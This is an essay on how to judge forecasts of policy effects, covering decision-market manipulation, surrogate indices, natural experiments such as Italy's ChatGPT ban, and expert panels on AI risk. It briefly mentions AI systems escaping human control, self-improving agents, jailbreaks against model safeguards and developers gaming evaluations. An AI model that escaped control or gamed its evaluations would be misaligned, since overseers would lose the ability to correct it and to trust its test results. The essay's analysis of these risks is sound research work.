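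Grant markets are hard to evaluate even when every funded project reports its results. Suppose 20 projects would each attract $5 million in new deposits if they received a grant, and each market's forecast is wrong by about $2 million in a random direction. The organization funds the five projects with the highest forecasts. Those forecasts will average about $7.4 million, so the markets will seem far too optimistic even though the 20 forecasts are unbiased overall. The results also don't show how much the other 15 projects would have grown with a grant, or how much the five would have grown without one. Giving some grants by lottery among the applicants would let the organization estimate both.

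Markets that compare token prices are also hard to check against outcomes. In the usual design, one version of the organization's token keeps its value only if a proposal passes, and another only if it fails. The organization adopts the proposal if the "pass" token trades higher by a set margin, such as 2%. Afterwards the losing token is worthless, so its earlier price can't be checked against an outcome. If the surviving token typically moves by 5% a day, chance alone will typically move it by about 27% over a month. An effect of 2% would be too small to detect, so even a long list of decisions followed by a rising token price would be little evidence that the markets chose well.

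*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a 2026 analysis, describes five ways to exploit a decision market. In its hypothetical example of the simplest attack, someone asks the organization to pay their own consulting company $1 million for work it doesn't need. The proposal would reduce the token's fair value from $1.00 to $0.98, but the proposer keeps buying "pass" tokens at $1.02, 4 cents more than they are worth. If other traders sell the proposer 10 million tokens, the scheme costs $400,000 and brings in $1 million. It becomes unprofitable only if they sell more than 25 million. If the proposal fails, the proposer gets the money back and loses almost nothing.

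Another attack exploits the same price distortion seen with coin B. A proposer asks for $600,000 for a marketing campaign before anyone knows whether a major exchange will take part. The campaign is worth $1.2 million with the exchange and $100,000 without it. The exchange has a 20% chance of joining, so the organization would lose $280,000 on average. But if traders expect the proposal to pass mainly when the exchange has joined, they will price the "pass" token as if it has.

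Sceptics are less willing to bet against vague proposals, because the missing details might turn out to be good. A proposer can also promise useful work but do it only if opposition makes manipulating the price more expensive than doing the work.

The remaining attack works even when prices accurately reflect the causal effects of a decision. A company that supplies trading services demands $500,000 to renew a contract worth $100,000, and threatens to withdraw its services if the organization refuses. Traders believe the threat, so the "fail" token drops to $0.965, while the "pass" token trades at $0.99. Passing the proposal is better than letting the company carry out its threat. An organization known to refuse such demands would receive fewer of them, but it cannot refuse if it must always choose the option with the higher price.

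A commenter on the analysis doubts that these attacks matter much in practice. The commenter argues that if an organization approves one proposal that drains 2% of its value, holders will expect more such proposals and value the token at perhaps 5% or 10% less, which makes the attack much harder to carry out. The author replies that passing one bad proposal need not make the next more likely to pass, since each has to clear the same margin. The commenter's argument seems strongest for blatant self-dealing and weakest for the marketing campaign, which looks like an ordinary business decision.

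Part of the answer is to let people who don't own the token bet against a proposal. Otherwise only existing holders can sell, and many of them will tolerate a small loss. A related worry, raised in Hanson's *No-Corner Futarchy*, is that a group that owns most of a token might be able to corner the market, because the token's supply is limited, while an organizer can always create more bets from cash. The 2026 analysis also recommends Dynomight's remedy of settling bets only when chance decides. For threats and vague terms, though, it offers no alternative to having someone screen proposals before trading starts, and a screener could block good proposals and let through their own.

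### What a market on an AI release or pause would need

Suppose a company asks a regulator to approve the release of a new AI model while a major safety test is still under way, and the regulator uses a market to help decide. If traders expect approval mainly when the test goes well, the "release" price will look reassuring before anyone has seen the result, just as coin B did. Under Hanson's remedies, the regulator would have to publish the result first, open a new market with delay as one of the options, and let evaluators and company staff trade.

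The regulator would also need a much deeper market than any of the scientific ones. In the market run by Holzmeister and colleagues, pushing the price by 5 points cost an expected 25 cents or so. To raise that cost to $1 million with the same pricing formula, the regulator would have to be prepared to lose up to $138 million to traders. Opposing traders would make manipulation more expensive, but a company expecting billions in revenue from a release could still afford it. Requiring disclosure of who holds large positions, as stock markets often do, would help traders recognize when an interested party is pushing the price.

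Markets also have trouble pricing small probabilities. If a market puts the chance of a serious incident within a year at 3%, a trader who believes it is 1% can pay 97 cents for a "no" contract they value at 99 cents, an expected return of about 2%. Manifold's newsletter points out that a savings account may pay 4%. The trader will therefore leave the price at 3%, and the price won't show whether the risk is 1% or 3%. The regulator could fix this by paying interest on deposits. But if the regulator is likely to cancel the bets, the expected profit is even smaller and may not justify the research.

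A company might threaten to stop fixing security flaws in its older models if the regulator blocks its new one. That would make blocking the release more dangerous, and market prices would reflect the added danger even if nobody manipulated them. The prices would then favour giving in, so the regulator would have to decide beforehand to disregard such threats and to punish companies that make them.

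Every option would also need a real chance of being chosen, with payments inversely proportional to that chance. The scientific markets could do this because a random draw only meant repeating an experiment that might otherwise not have been repeated. A regulator could get the same benefit by using a market to choose which AI systems to test instead of which to release. With 40 systems, it could test the ten that traders consider most dangerous, plus two drawn at random from the other 30, and pay 15 times as much for correct bets on those two. Companies would still be tempted to talk down the risks of their own systems, but a low market price would no longer guarantee that a system went untested. Applying this method to a worldwide pause would require a lottery over the decision itself, which no government has shown any sign of accepting.

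## Observational evidence: proxy metrics and natural experiments

A government that refuses to hold a lottery can still check forecasts against a *proxy metric*, a near-term quantity that people measure in place of the outcome they care about. Suppose officials want to know whether security inspections at software firms would prevent serious breaches over the next five years. Forecasts of breaches would resolve too late to help them, but an organizer could count each firm's unpatched security flaws after three months. Forecasts of that count are useful only if unpatched flaws lead to breaches and the inspections work mainly by getting firms to patch them.

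### The surrogate index

The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang developed the *surrogate index*, which combines several proxy metrics into one estimate of a long-term effect. It takes three steps:

1. Use past records that contain both the early measures and the late outcome to learn how one predicts the other.
2. Apply the new policy to some firms and not others, preferably at random, and record everyone's early measures.
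3. Predict each firm's late outcome from its early measures, then compare the average predictions with and without the policy.

Let S be a firm's early measures, and let μ(S) be the average late outcome in the past data for firms with those measures. The estimated effect is

average of μ(S) with the policy − average of μ(S) without it.

Here is an example with invented numbers.

| Unpatched flaws after three months | Past firms breached within five years | Share of firms with the programme | Share of firms without it |
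|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Some | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Many | 40% | 20% | 40% |

The predicted breach rate is 19% with the programme (0.5 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% + 0.2 × 40%) and 25% without it. After three months, the officials can therefore estimate that the programme will cut the five-year breach rate by 6 percentage points.

Choosing the firms at random makes the two groups similar at the start. As *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) explains, the method also needs two assumptions that randomization does not guarantee. One is *surrogacy*, which means that once we know a firm's early measures and background, knowing whether it joined the programme does not help us predict a breach. Surrogacy would fail if inspectors kept copies of the firms' code and attackers stole them. If that added 3 points to the risk at every inspected firm, the true reduction would be 3 points instead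 of 6.

*Comparability* means that the early measures still predict the late outcome as they did in the past data. Suppose attackers now use AI to exploit flaws within hours, so that firms with few, some and many unpatched flaws face breach risks of 30%, 35% and 40%. The programme would then lower the breach rate only from 35.5% to 33.5%.

The surrogacy assumption is especially hard to satisfy for permanent laws. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) points out that a permanent change keeps affecting people after the early measurements, so those measurements cannot capture its whole effect.

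Past data can also mislead. Well-managed firms may patch quickly and also train their staff to spot fraudulent emails, in which case a programme that only speeds up patching will achieve less than the index predicts. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that this kind of confounding leads to overestimates, and describes how even the predicted direction of an effect can be wrong. For example, a change to an online service might greatly increase use among loyal customers and slightly reduce it among those close to leaving, so that average use rises but more people cancel.

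### When fewer reports mean more harm

A policy can also change what a proxy measures. Suppose a country has 100 serious AI incidents a year and companies report 60 of them. The government then starts fining companies for each incident they report. The next year there are 110 incidents, but companies report only 33, so reported incidents fall by 45% while actual incidents rise by 10%. An index fitted to the old data would predict less harm, because fewer reports used to mean fewer incidents.

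A good rule can look harmful for the same reason. If the government instead protected companies that reported incidents, incidents might fall to 80 while the share reported rose to 90%. That would produce 72 reports, making it look as if incidents had increased by 20%. Officials could detect both errors with a measure that the companies do not control, such as insurance claims or inspections of randomly chosen firms.

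Counting only voluntary disclosure labels would have badly underestimated how much US political campaigns used generative AI. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) used detection software on candidates' websites, emails and social media posts. It found that AI-generated content rose significantly from 2023 to 2025 and that campaigns often did not disclose it.

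### Checks against long trials

Online companies can test proxies because they run thousands of randomized trials and continue a few for months or years. Sigerson and colleagues drew on a workshop of 26 specialists from 15 platforms and four universities. The participants largely agreed that early and late effects usually point in the same direction but often differ in size. The table shows some of the exceptions and larger shifts they collected.

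| Change tested | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pinterest added notification badges | 7% more daily users | 2.5% more |
| Facebook switched off some quality filters for a group of users | About 0.4% more posts viewed after a month | Lower overall activity after two years |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" videos | 0.5% less viewing after three weeks | More viewing than in the comparison group after three months |
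| Pandora changed how many advertisements it played | Effect measured after two months | Up to more than twice as large after a year |

Anyone who stopped measuring after a month would have judged removing the quality filters at Facebook a success. Evaluations of safety rules may be prone to the same error, since the rules' drawbacks often appear well before their benefits.

Evidence from Netflix is more reassuring. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) examined the company's trials. According to Sigerson and colleagues, decisions made after two weeks would have agreed with those made after two months in 95% of the trials. But agreement can be high simply because few changes deserve to be launched. If only 5% did, a rule of never launching anything would also be right 95% of the time. Two months is also a short time for judging the effects of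 a law.

*Targeting for Long-Term Outcomes* (2020) covers a longer period. From the first month onwards, estimates based on a surrogate index were indistinguishable from those based on the revenue the company had actually received after 18 months. Choosing whom to target by early revenue alone had no detectable benefit, so how researchers combined the early measures mattered.

A 21-month trial at Pandora shows the danger of learning the link from ordinary records. Sigerson and colleagues report that estimates from several statistical methods that did not use the random assignment were often biased when compared with the trial's results, and sometimes got the direction of the effect wrong. Most of the workshop's participants therefore preferred to learn an index from earlier trials, but this requires at least as many long trials as the index has early measures. An index of four measures for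 AI laws would need at least four long trials of similar laws, and hardly any exist.

The trials also have to resemble the new policy. One participant gave the example of a company that finds people who return after seven days tend to stay for 60. If it then sends everyone a notification every seven days, more people will return on day seven, but they may be no more likely to stay.

### Why catastrophe is the hard case

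A surrogate index for human extinction would require past cases in which different early measures led to different outcomes, but humanity survived in every past case. An index fitted to these records would predict no chance of extinction whatever the early measures were, and so would estimate that every policy has no effect.

Researchers would have more data if they used a smaller disaster as the late outcome, but inferring extinction risk from it would be as uncertain as inferring it from bets on lesser disasters. A policy might reduce ordinary cyberattacks without affecting the chance that a highly capable AI system escapes human control.

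### Choosing proxies for AI policy

A useful proxy changes soon after the policy does, is hard to manipulate, and plausibly lies on the causal path between the policy and the harm. No common measure of AI risk does well on all three.

| Proxy | How soon it moves | How companies could game it | Link to serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Within months for common problems | Report less, or call incidents minor | Small incidents may share causes with large ones |
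| Evaluation results | Often before a model's release | Train on the test, or submit a different version | Dangerous abilities matter, but so do access and defences |
| Time to patch flaws | Within weeks | Fix easy flaws first, or start the clock late | Strong for cyberattacks, weak for most other dangers |
| Compute use | During training | Hide chips or rent computing power abroad | Indirect, through what the models can do |

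Time to patch flaws seems the best of these metrics for cyber risk, especially if inspectors report the flaws themselves and so know the date each was reported. Evaluation results cover more kinds of danger. A regulator could make them harder to game by keeping the questions secret and testing the version the public uses. Even then, a low score on a hacking test would not guarantee fewer attacks.

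Compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run models, is hard to observe. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that US export controls on AI chips do not by themselves let officials verify who uses a chip after its sale, detect shipments through third countries, or stop restricted companies from renting equivalent power through cloud services. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that its database covers only 10% to 20% of China's AI computing performance. If coverage fell from 20% to 10%, actual performance could double without changing the recorded total.

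Restricting compute can also make it a less reliable proxy for model capability. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that after the 2022 export controls, Chinese researchers shifted their attention towards methods that need less compute. If those methods work, a given amount of compute will produce a more capable model than past data suggest.

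Using several proxies reduces the damage when one fails. In their 2022 report on existential risk, Karger and colleagues recommend clusters of early-warning signs that are each closely related to the long-run outcome but not to one another. Incident reports and companies' safety statements would make a poor cluster, because a company that hides problems will distort both. Combining patching times with secret tests of new models would be better.

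### Conditional trees

When no past data link early events to the final outcome, researchers can ask experts to estimate the link. In a *conditional tree*, experts name near-term events that would change their view of a distant risk and estimate by how much. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tested this method at the Forecasting Research Institute in *Conditional Trees* (2024). The distant risk was human extinction caused by AI by 2100, defined as AI reducing the world's population below 5,000.

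Researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Participants looked for events that were at least 10% likely and would substantially shift their estimate of extinction risk. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with precise resolution rules. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute rating each question, and the researchers used their ratings, along with ratings by stand-ins for the experts, to choose a smaller set for detailed study.

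To measure how informative a question is, the researchers estimated the share of a person's uncertainty about extinction that the answer would remove on average. If p is the probability of extinction, we can measure the uncertainty as

H(p) = −p ln(p) − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

One superforecaster put the risk of extinction at 0.1%. The forecaster saw a 0.5% chance that by 2030 AI systems would shut many people out of something essential, such as their bank accounts or elections. If this happened, the forecaster would raise the estimate of extinction to 10%, and if it didn't, the estimate would fall to about 0.05%. Learning whether it happens would reduce the forecaster's uncertainty about extinction by 25% on average, from 0.0079 to 0.0059. The reduction is this large because half of the forecaster's total extinction risk comes from worlds in which the event happens.

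The researchers compared 13 questions from the interviews with ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular questions. Among those resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). For questions resolving between 2040 and 2070, the ratio was 11, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

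The result is promising, but the ninefold figure is fragile. The question about AI shutting people out scored 3.55% on average across eight people. Without the person in the example, the average would be about 0.5%, which is still higher than the best popular question's 0.28%. All the raters were sceptics, whose estimates of extinction risk averaged 0.25%. The popular questions were also a weak baseline, since nobody had written them to be informative about extinction.

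A separate group of 11 experts put the extinction risk at about 17% on average and found different questions informative. Questions resolving by 2030 reduced their uncertainty by only 0.6% on average, compared with 5.9% for later ones. If they are right, officials would learn little about extinction risk from even well-chosen near-term proxies.

An organizer could use a tree to estimate a policy's effect. Suppose an expert puts the risk of extinction at 20% if a certain warning event happens and 5% if it doesn't, and forecasters expect a policy to cut the chance of the event from 30% to 10%. The policy then lowers the estimated risk from 9.5% to 6.5%. This method is a surrogate index in which an expert's judgment replaces the past data, so it needs the same assumptions.

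The calculation is wrong if the event reveals a danger without causing it. McCaslin and colleagues did not ask for causal links. One of their questions was whether the world in 2070 would still lack a highly capable AI system that reliably does what people intend. The superforecasters thought extinction was less likely if the answer was yes, probably because such a world might have no highly capable AI at all. That would not be a reason to block safety research. Similarly, a rule that stopped companies from looking for dangerous behaviour in their models would produce fewer warnings without making anyone safer.

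### Natural experiments on an AI ban

Researchers can sometimes estimate a policy's effect after the fact from a *natural experiment*, in which a change affects some people but not other, similar people, for reasons unrelated to the outcome. The usual method is *difference-in-differences*. If the share of Italian programmers active on a typical day falls from 40% to 38% during a ban, while the French share rises from 40% to 41%, the estimated effect of the ban is −3 percentage points. This assumes that the Italian share would also have risen by one point without the ban.

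Italy created a natural experiment on 1 April 2023, when its data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. The ban lasted about four weeks. Several research teams compared Italian programmers with those in nearby countries, using public records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) studied more than 8,000 professional users. Among those who listed an employer or other organization, the chance of releasing software on a given day fell by about half in the first two business days, then recovered. Their overall activity did not change significantly. Its replacement, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), covered more than 36,000 users, and its main result was very different. Less experienced programmers were about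 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days, and the quality of their work improved. Experienced programmers did slightly less routine work.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) then found that losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4%, and that mainly novices had gained from having it. The study covered 88,022 users over 16 weeks, whereas the 2024 paper compared four working days before the ban with four after it. Bonabi and colleagues argue that software projects take too long for such a short period to show the full effect. This is plausible, but the studies also used different measures of output and different comparison countries, which may explain some of the disagreement.

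*The impact of generative AI on information processing*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, compared Italian and foreign financial analysts who covered the same companies. During the ban, the ItalItalian analysts used AI less and issued fewer earnings forecasts relative to the foreign analysts.

All of these studies estimate the effect of an incomplete ban on one product. Italians could still use GitHub's AI coding tool and other chatbots, and Kreitmeir and Raschky found signs that many used software to get around the block. The results are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if companies everywhere stopped training more capable models.

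### Natural experiments on AI laws and export controls

Between 2019 and 2025, 26 US states passed laws that banned deceptive AI-generated election content or required its disclosure. Gueorguieva and colleagues compared the campaigns of 12,977 candidates in states with and without these laws. Overall, candidates in states with these laws did not produce measurably less AI-generated content. They produced modestly less in federal races, but not in state or municipal ones.

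This does not show that the laws failed, because most of them cover only "materially deceptive" content, while the researchers counted all the AI-generated text and images they could detect. A campaign could stop making fake videos of its opponent and use AI to write more of its emails. A forecaster who correctly predicted less deception could still be marked wrong if an organizer used this study to settle the question.

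Studies of US chip controls show how widely a policy's effects can spread. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) estimates that four rounds of controls on exports to China between 2020 and 2023 reduced US chip exports to China by 21% and raised other countries' exports of chip-making equipment to China by 66%. The increase in equipment exports became visible only after about eight months, so a forecast question that resolved at six months would have missed it.

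Spillovers like these can also make the comparison group invalid. US exports of chip-making equipment did not change significantly, while Japan's rose by 65%. If US exports had stayed exactly level, a researcher using Japan as the comparison group would have wrongly concluded that the controls cut US exports by 39%.

Other studies measured what happened to companies:

- Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, estimate that being on a US trade blacklist cut Chinese firms' revenue by 58% and employment by 33%, but did not significantly affect a measure of whether they could pay their debts. The US government doesn't choose these firms at random, and some may have moved business to new companies that the data do not cover.
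- Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, found that Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods more than quadrupled their patent applications related to those goods.
- CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* looked at 30 leading chip companies in the United States and allied countries and found no substantial evidence that the controls had harmed their innovation.

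Jin and colleagues also found that Chinese developers copied far more open AI projects around major US policy announcements, and that US developers' activity rose much less. They describe this as an association, since other events could have contributed.

These findings can all be true, because a policy can shrink the targeted firms while encouraging their suppliers to innovate. They do not establish whether the controls slowed China's progress in AI. A forecasting question about whether the controls "worked" could be settled fairly only if the organizer had defined success in advance.

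### Paying forecasters on a later study

An organizer can promise to score forecasts of a policy's effect against a future study's estimate. Before the policy begins, the organizer chooses the outcome, data, comparison group, period and statistical method, and hires a research team. Forecasters then predict what the study will estimate. If the study finds a 21% fall in exports, the squared error is 1 for a forecast of 20% and 256 for a forecast of 5%.

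Scoring forecasts against a natural experiment rewards causal forecasting, because the comparison group stands in for the world without the policy. But as with proxy scoring, forecasters do best by reporting the estimate they expect the study to produce, even if they think the true effect is different. Bias in the study therefore encourages them to misreport their beliefs, while random error only makes scores a noisier measure of skill. For example, a forecaster who believes that a rule will cut AI incidents by 20%, but expects the study to rely on company reports and find a 30% cut, gets the best expected score by reporting 30%.

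Studies of the Italian ban show how the choice of study could decide which forecaster gets paid. The first paper appeared in April 2023, its replacement in 2024, and the study by Bonabi and colleagues in 2025. A forecaster who predicted a 6% fall in novices' output would have lost to one who predicted a 10% rise if the organizer had used the 2024 paper, but would probably have won if the organizer had waited for the 2025 study.

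To limit disputes, the organizer could hire two independent teams, publish their plans in advance and settle bets using the average of their estimates. The rules should also prohibit the researchers from betting and specify whether later corrections count. Ignoring corrections lets the organizer pay sooner but may reward the wrong people, while waiting for them ties up the forecasters' money. A $1,000 deposit would earn about $217 in interest over five years at 4%, so forecasters would need at least that much in compensation.

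Results could realistically take several years. Bonnet and colleagues published theirs more than two years after the last round of export controls they studied. Such results could still help officials learn whose forecasts to trust on the next set of controls, but they would come too late for the original decision. If officials never adopt the policy, there will be no study and the organizer will have to return the deposits. A worldwide pause on AI training would leave researchers no country to use as a comparison.

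## Expert panels and AI forecasters on AI policy

When officials have no outcome to wait for and no other country to compare theirs with, they can still ask specialists. In *expert elicitation*, an organizer gathers specialists' probabilities by a fixed procedure. Many of the numbers people quote in debates about AI policy come from such panels, and how useful those numbers are depends heavily on how the organizer asked for them.

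### Wording and order

To get a causal forecast, the organizer has to ask about a policy that takes effect immediately, with the rest of the world as it is today. To show the problem with a later start, Karger and colleagues imagine asking forecasters in March 2020 how a mask mandate starting in March 2021 would affect deaths. The forecasters would first have had to imagine every state the pandemic might have reached by then, and estimate the mandate's effect in each. A question about an AI training pause starting next year has the same problem, because nobody knows how capable the models will be by then.

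Karger and colleagues compare each policy with a baseline forecast of what will actually happen. That baseline may include some chance that the government adopts the policy later, so the comparison can understate the policy's effect. Suppose a pause would cut the risk of a major incident from 10% to 7%, and forecasters see a 20% chance that the government will soon impose a pause anyway. Their baseline is then 9.4%, so the pause appears to reduce the risk by 2.4 points instead of 3. The organizer can avoid this by asking for a baseline forecast that assumes the government rules the policy out.

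Panel members should also answer alone before they discuss the question. Once people have seen a respected colleague's number, they tend to move towards it, and the organizer can no longer tell whether similar answers were reached independently. Discussion is useful afterwards because it spreads evidence that only one or two members have.

### Weighting experts by test questions

The simplest way to combine a panel's answers is to average them. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. It works in four steps:

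1. The organizer mixes in questions whose answers the organizer knows, or soon will, and the experts don't.
2. For each one, an expert gives three values, which the truth should fall below 5%, 50% and 95% of the time.
3. The organizer calculates how likely a perfectly calibrated expert would be to do at least this badly by chance. This is the calibration score.
4. The organizer multiplies that score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, and uses the product as the expert's weight. Experts with very low calibration scores get no weight.

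For a calibrated expert answering 20 test questions, about one true value should fall below the expert's lowest estimate, nine in each of the two middle intervals, and one above the highest estimate. An expert whose counts are 2, 8, 9 and 1 has a calibration score of 0.83. An overconfident expert with counts of 6, 4, 5 and 5 scores about 0.000014. Even if the second expert scored three times as high for narrow ranges, the first would get roughly 20,000 times as much weight.

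In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies that had used the method. Weighted panels beat simple averages in 32 of them, but they were scored on the same test questions that had set the weights. When Colson and Cooke used some of the questions to set the weights and the rest to score the panels, weighted panels did better in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that combines calibration with the narrowness of the ranges. Their advantage came from narrower ranges, since the simple averages were better calibrated.

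Good test questions about AI policy would be hard to write because hardly any policies have known effects. Questions about AI benchmarks are easy to find but test a different skill. In the counterfactual competition that Widmer and colleagues described, weighting people by their accuracy on factual questions did not help.

### The COVID-19 tournament

Karger and colleagues ran the closest test of policy forecasting in the summer of 2020. They recruited two teams of about a dozen people with excellent forecasting records and asked them how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. Eleven were single measures, such as a federal mask mandate, and two were bundles. The forecasters were told to assume that the government introduced each policy immediately and nationwide, with all else equal, so these were causal forecasts. They worked alone for the first four days of the two-week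 tournament, then discussed the questions within their teams. Their bonuses depended on how well they matched the other team's median, a method called reciprocal scoring.

The forecasters expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to prevent the most deaths, more than 40,000 in 2020. They expected the mask mandate alone to prevent about 30,000, and a $20 billion prize for a vaccine to prevent the fewest. The teams' rankings had a correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

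The forecasters did much worse on the total number of deaths, which they could later check. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, but the United States reported just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but the country had passed 316,000 by the end of September. The 2020 error of 99,000 is more than twice the largest effect they estimated for any policy. Their ranking of the policies could still be right, however. If a mask mandate would have prevented the same share of actual deaths as of forecast deaths, it would have saved about 41,000 people instead of 30,000, and other policies' effects might have grown in proportion.

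Later research supports part of the ranking. Karger and colleagues cite a study of 114 areas in Europe, which found that limits on large gatherings were among the least effective measures and that strict mask rules probably did more than closing schools and universities. Both findings fit the forecasts. But the forecasters ranked the stay-at-home order as the best single measure, and several studies found only weak evidence that such orders worked. Karger and colleagues suggest that the order in their question was stricter than most real ones. That may be right, but it also shows that such forecasts are hard to disprove.

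The agreement between the teams is weak evidence that either was right. Both could read the same epidemiological models and news stories, and both had a financial reason to give the answer they expected from the other. Some agreement also follows from logic, since a bundle that contains a mask mandate should normally save at least as many lives as the mandate alone. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said their forecasts had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average.

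### What panels have said about AI policy

In 2023 the forecasting site Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had called for a six-month pause on the most advanced AI development, held a two-day workshop called AI Pathways. About 20 experts and professional forecasters took part, and five or six answered each question. One topic was *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems improve themselves and the improved versions make further improvements. Participants gave a 90% chance that AI agents would do this if the government did not restrict access to APIs, the interfaces through which programs use a model. They gave a 67% chance if restrictions stopped models from calling themselves.

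Metaculus concluded that, for anyone worried about self-improving agents, making these restrictions more likely was "potentially a high impact intervention". This treats a conditional forecast as a causal one. Participants gave the restrictions only a 7% chance by 2027, so worlds that have them are unusual, perhaps because a disaster has already happened. Participants put the chance of US limits on computing power for AI training by 2025 at 10%, or 30% if a moderate AI catastrophe came first. If API restrictions also tend to follow disasters, the 67% comes partly from worlds where AI is already dangerous, and the restrictions would help more than the 23-point gap implies. They would help less than the gap implies if they come mainly from unusually careful governments.

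*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, used better wording. The median expert saw a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The median rose to 1.25% when the experts were told to assume that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against *jailbreaks* (tricks that get around a model's safety rules) and the law required companies that make synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. On these medians, the safeguards would remove about 89% of the added risk.

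The question held AI capabilities fixed, which removed one obvious reason why risk and safeguards might rise together. The forecast is therefore closer to a causal one than the workshop's, but it is still conditional, because the experts could have imagined that a world with the safeguards would also have better public health and policing in general.

The same study found that the risk would rise to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

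The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers new questions in waves. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the ninth wave, from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 2% chance that an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100 if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and a 10% chance if it progresses rapidly.

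This gap doesn't measure the benefit of slowing AI down by law, because the risk may depend on why progress is slow. If progress is slow because the research is hard, no company is close to anything dangerous. Under a legal pause, companies might know how to build dangerous systems and be waiting for permission, or they might carry on in secret.

LEAP also asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but this did not count because the company had already released them. Forecasts like this cover whether governments will act, but not what their action would achieve.

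*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed economists and other experts and found that they disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI will advance. If the same is true of safety, agreement about timelines would leave most policy arguments unsettled.

In the largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues about AI in general. Depending on the wording of the question, 38% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. For some questions about timing, respondents had to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", which may rule out a long pause.

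| Panel | What the question asked | Median answers | Type of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus workshop | Self-improving AI agents, without and with API restrictions | 90% and 67% | Conditional |
| Williams and colleagues | Human-caused epidemic in 2028, assuming a given AI ability, without and with safeguards | 1.25% and 0.4% | Conditional, but nearer to causal |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP | AI-related catastrophe by 2100, with slow and rapid progress | 2% and 10% | Conditional on a scenario, with no policy specified |
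| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP | A major government restricts a release by 2030 | 50% | Forecast of a policy, not of its effects |

The institute reported from an earlier LEAP question that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the panel was actually asked what percentage of panelists in 2030 will say that the "rapid" scenario fits best. This small difference in wording changes what the 23% means. Suppose an expert sees a 10% chance of clearly rapid progress, in which case 90% of panelists would choose "rapid", and expects 15% to choose it otherwise. The expert should answer about 23%, though they see only a 10% chance of rapid progress.

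According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute has since corrected its report. The purpose of the odd wording was to give the organizers something to score once the panel answers in 2030.

### A causal forecast that researchers could check

AI's effect on biological risk depends partly on whether AI helps novices do laboratory work, which a randomized trial can measure. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and several AI models. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to forecast what share of each group would complete all three core tasks.

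| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | +8 points |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 points |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

The percentages correspond to about five successes in one group and four in the other, so the trial could not have detected a small benefit. But its margin of error is 7 or 8 points, which makes the 15-point benefit the forecasters expected very unlikely. The superforecasters came closest, although the differences between groups of forecasters could be due to chance.

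The researchers also had 12 questions from the trial with known answers, much like Cooke's test questions, and they picked out the 15 people who had done best on them. This group's median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole panel, but individual estimates varied so much that the gap means little. After learning the trial's results, 65 of the forecasters answered a second survey, and their median fell slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their forecast, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged.

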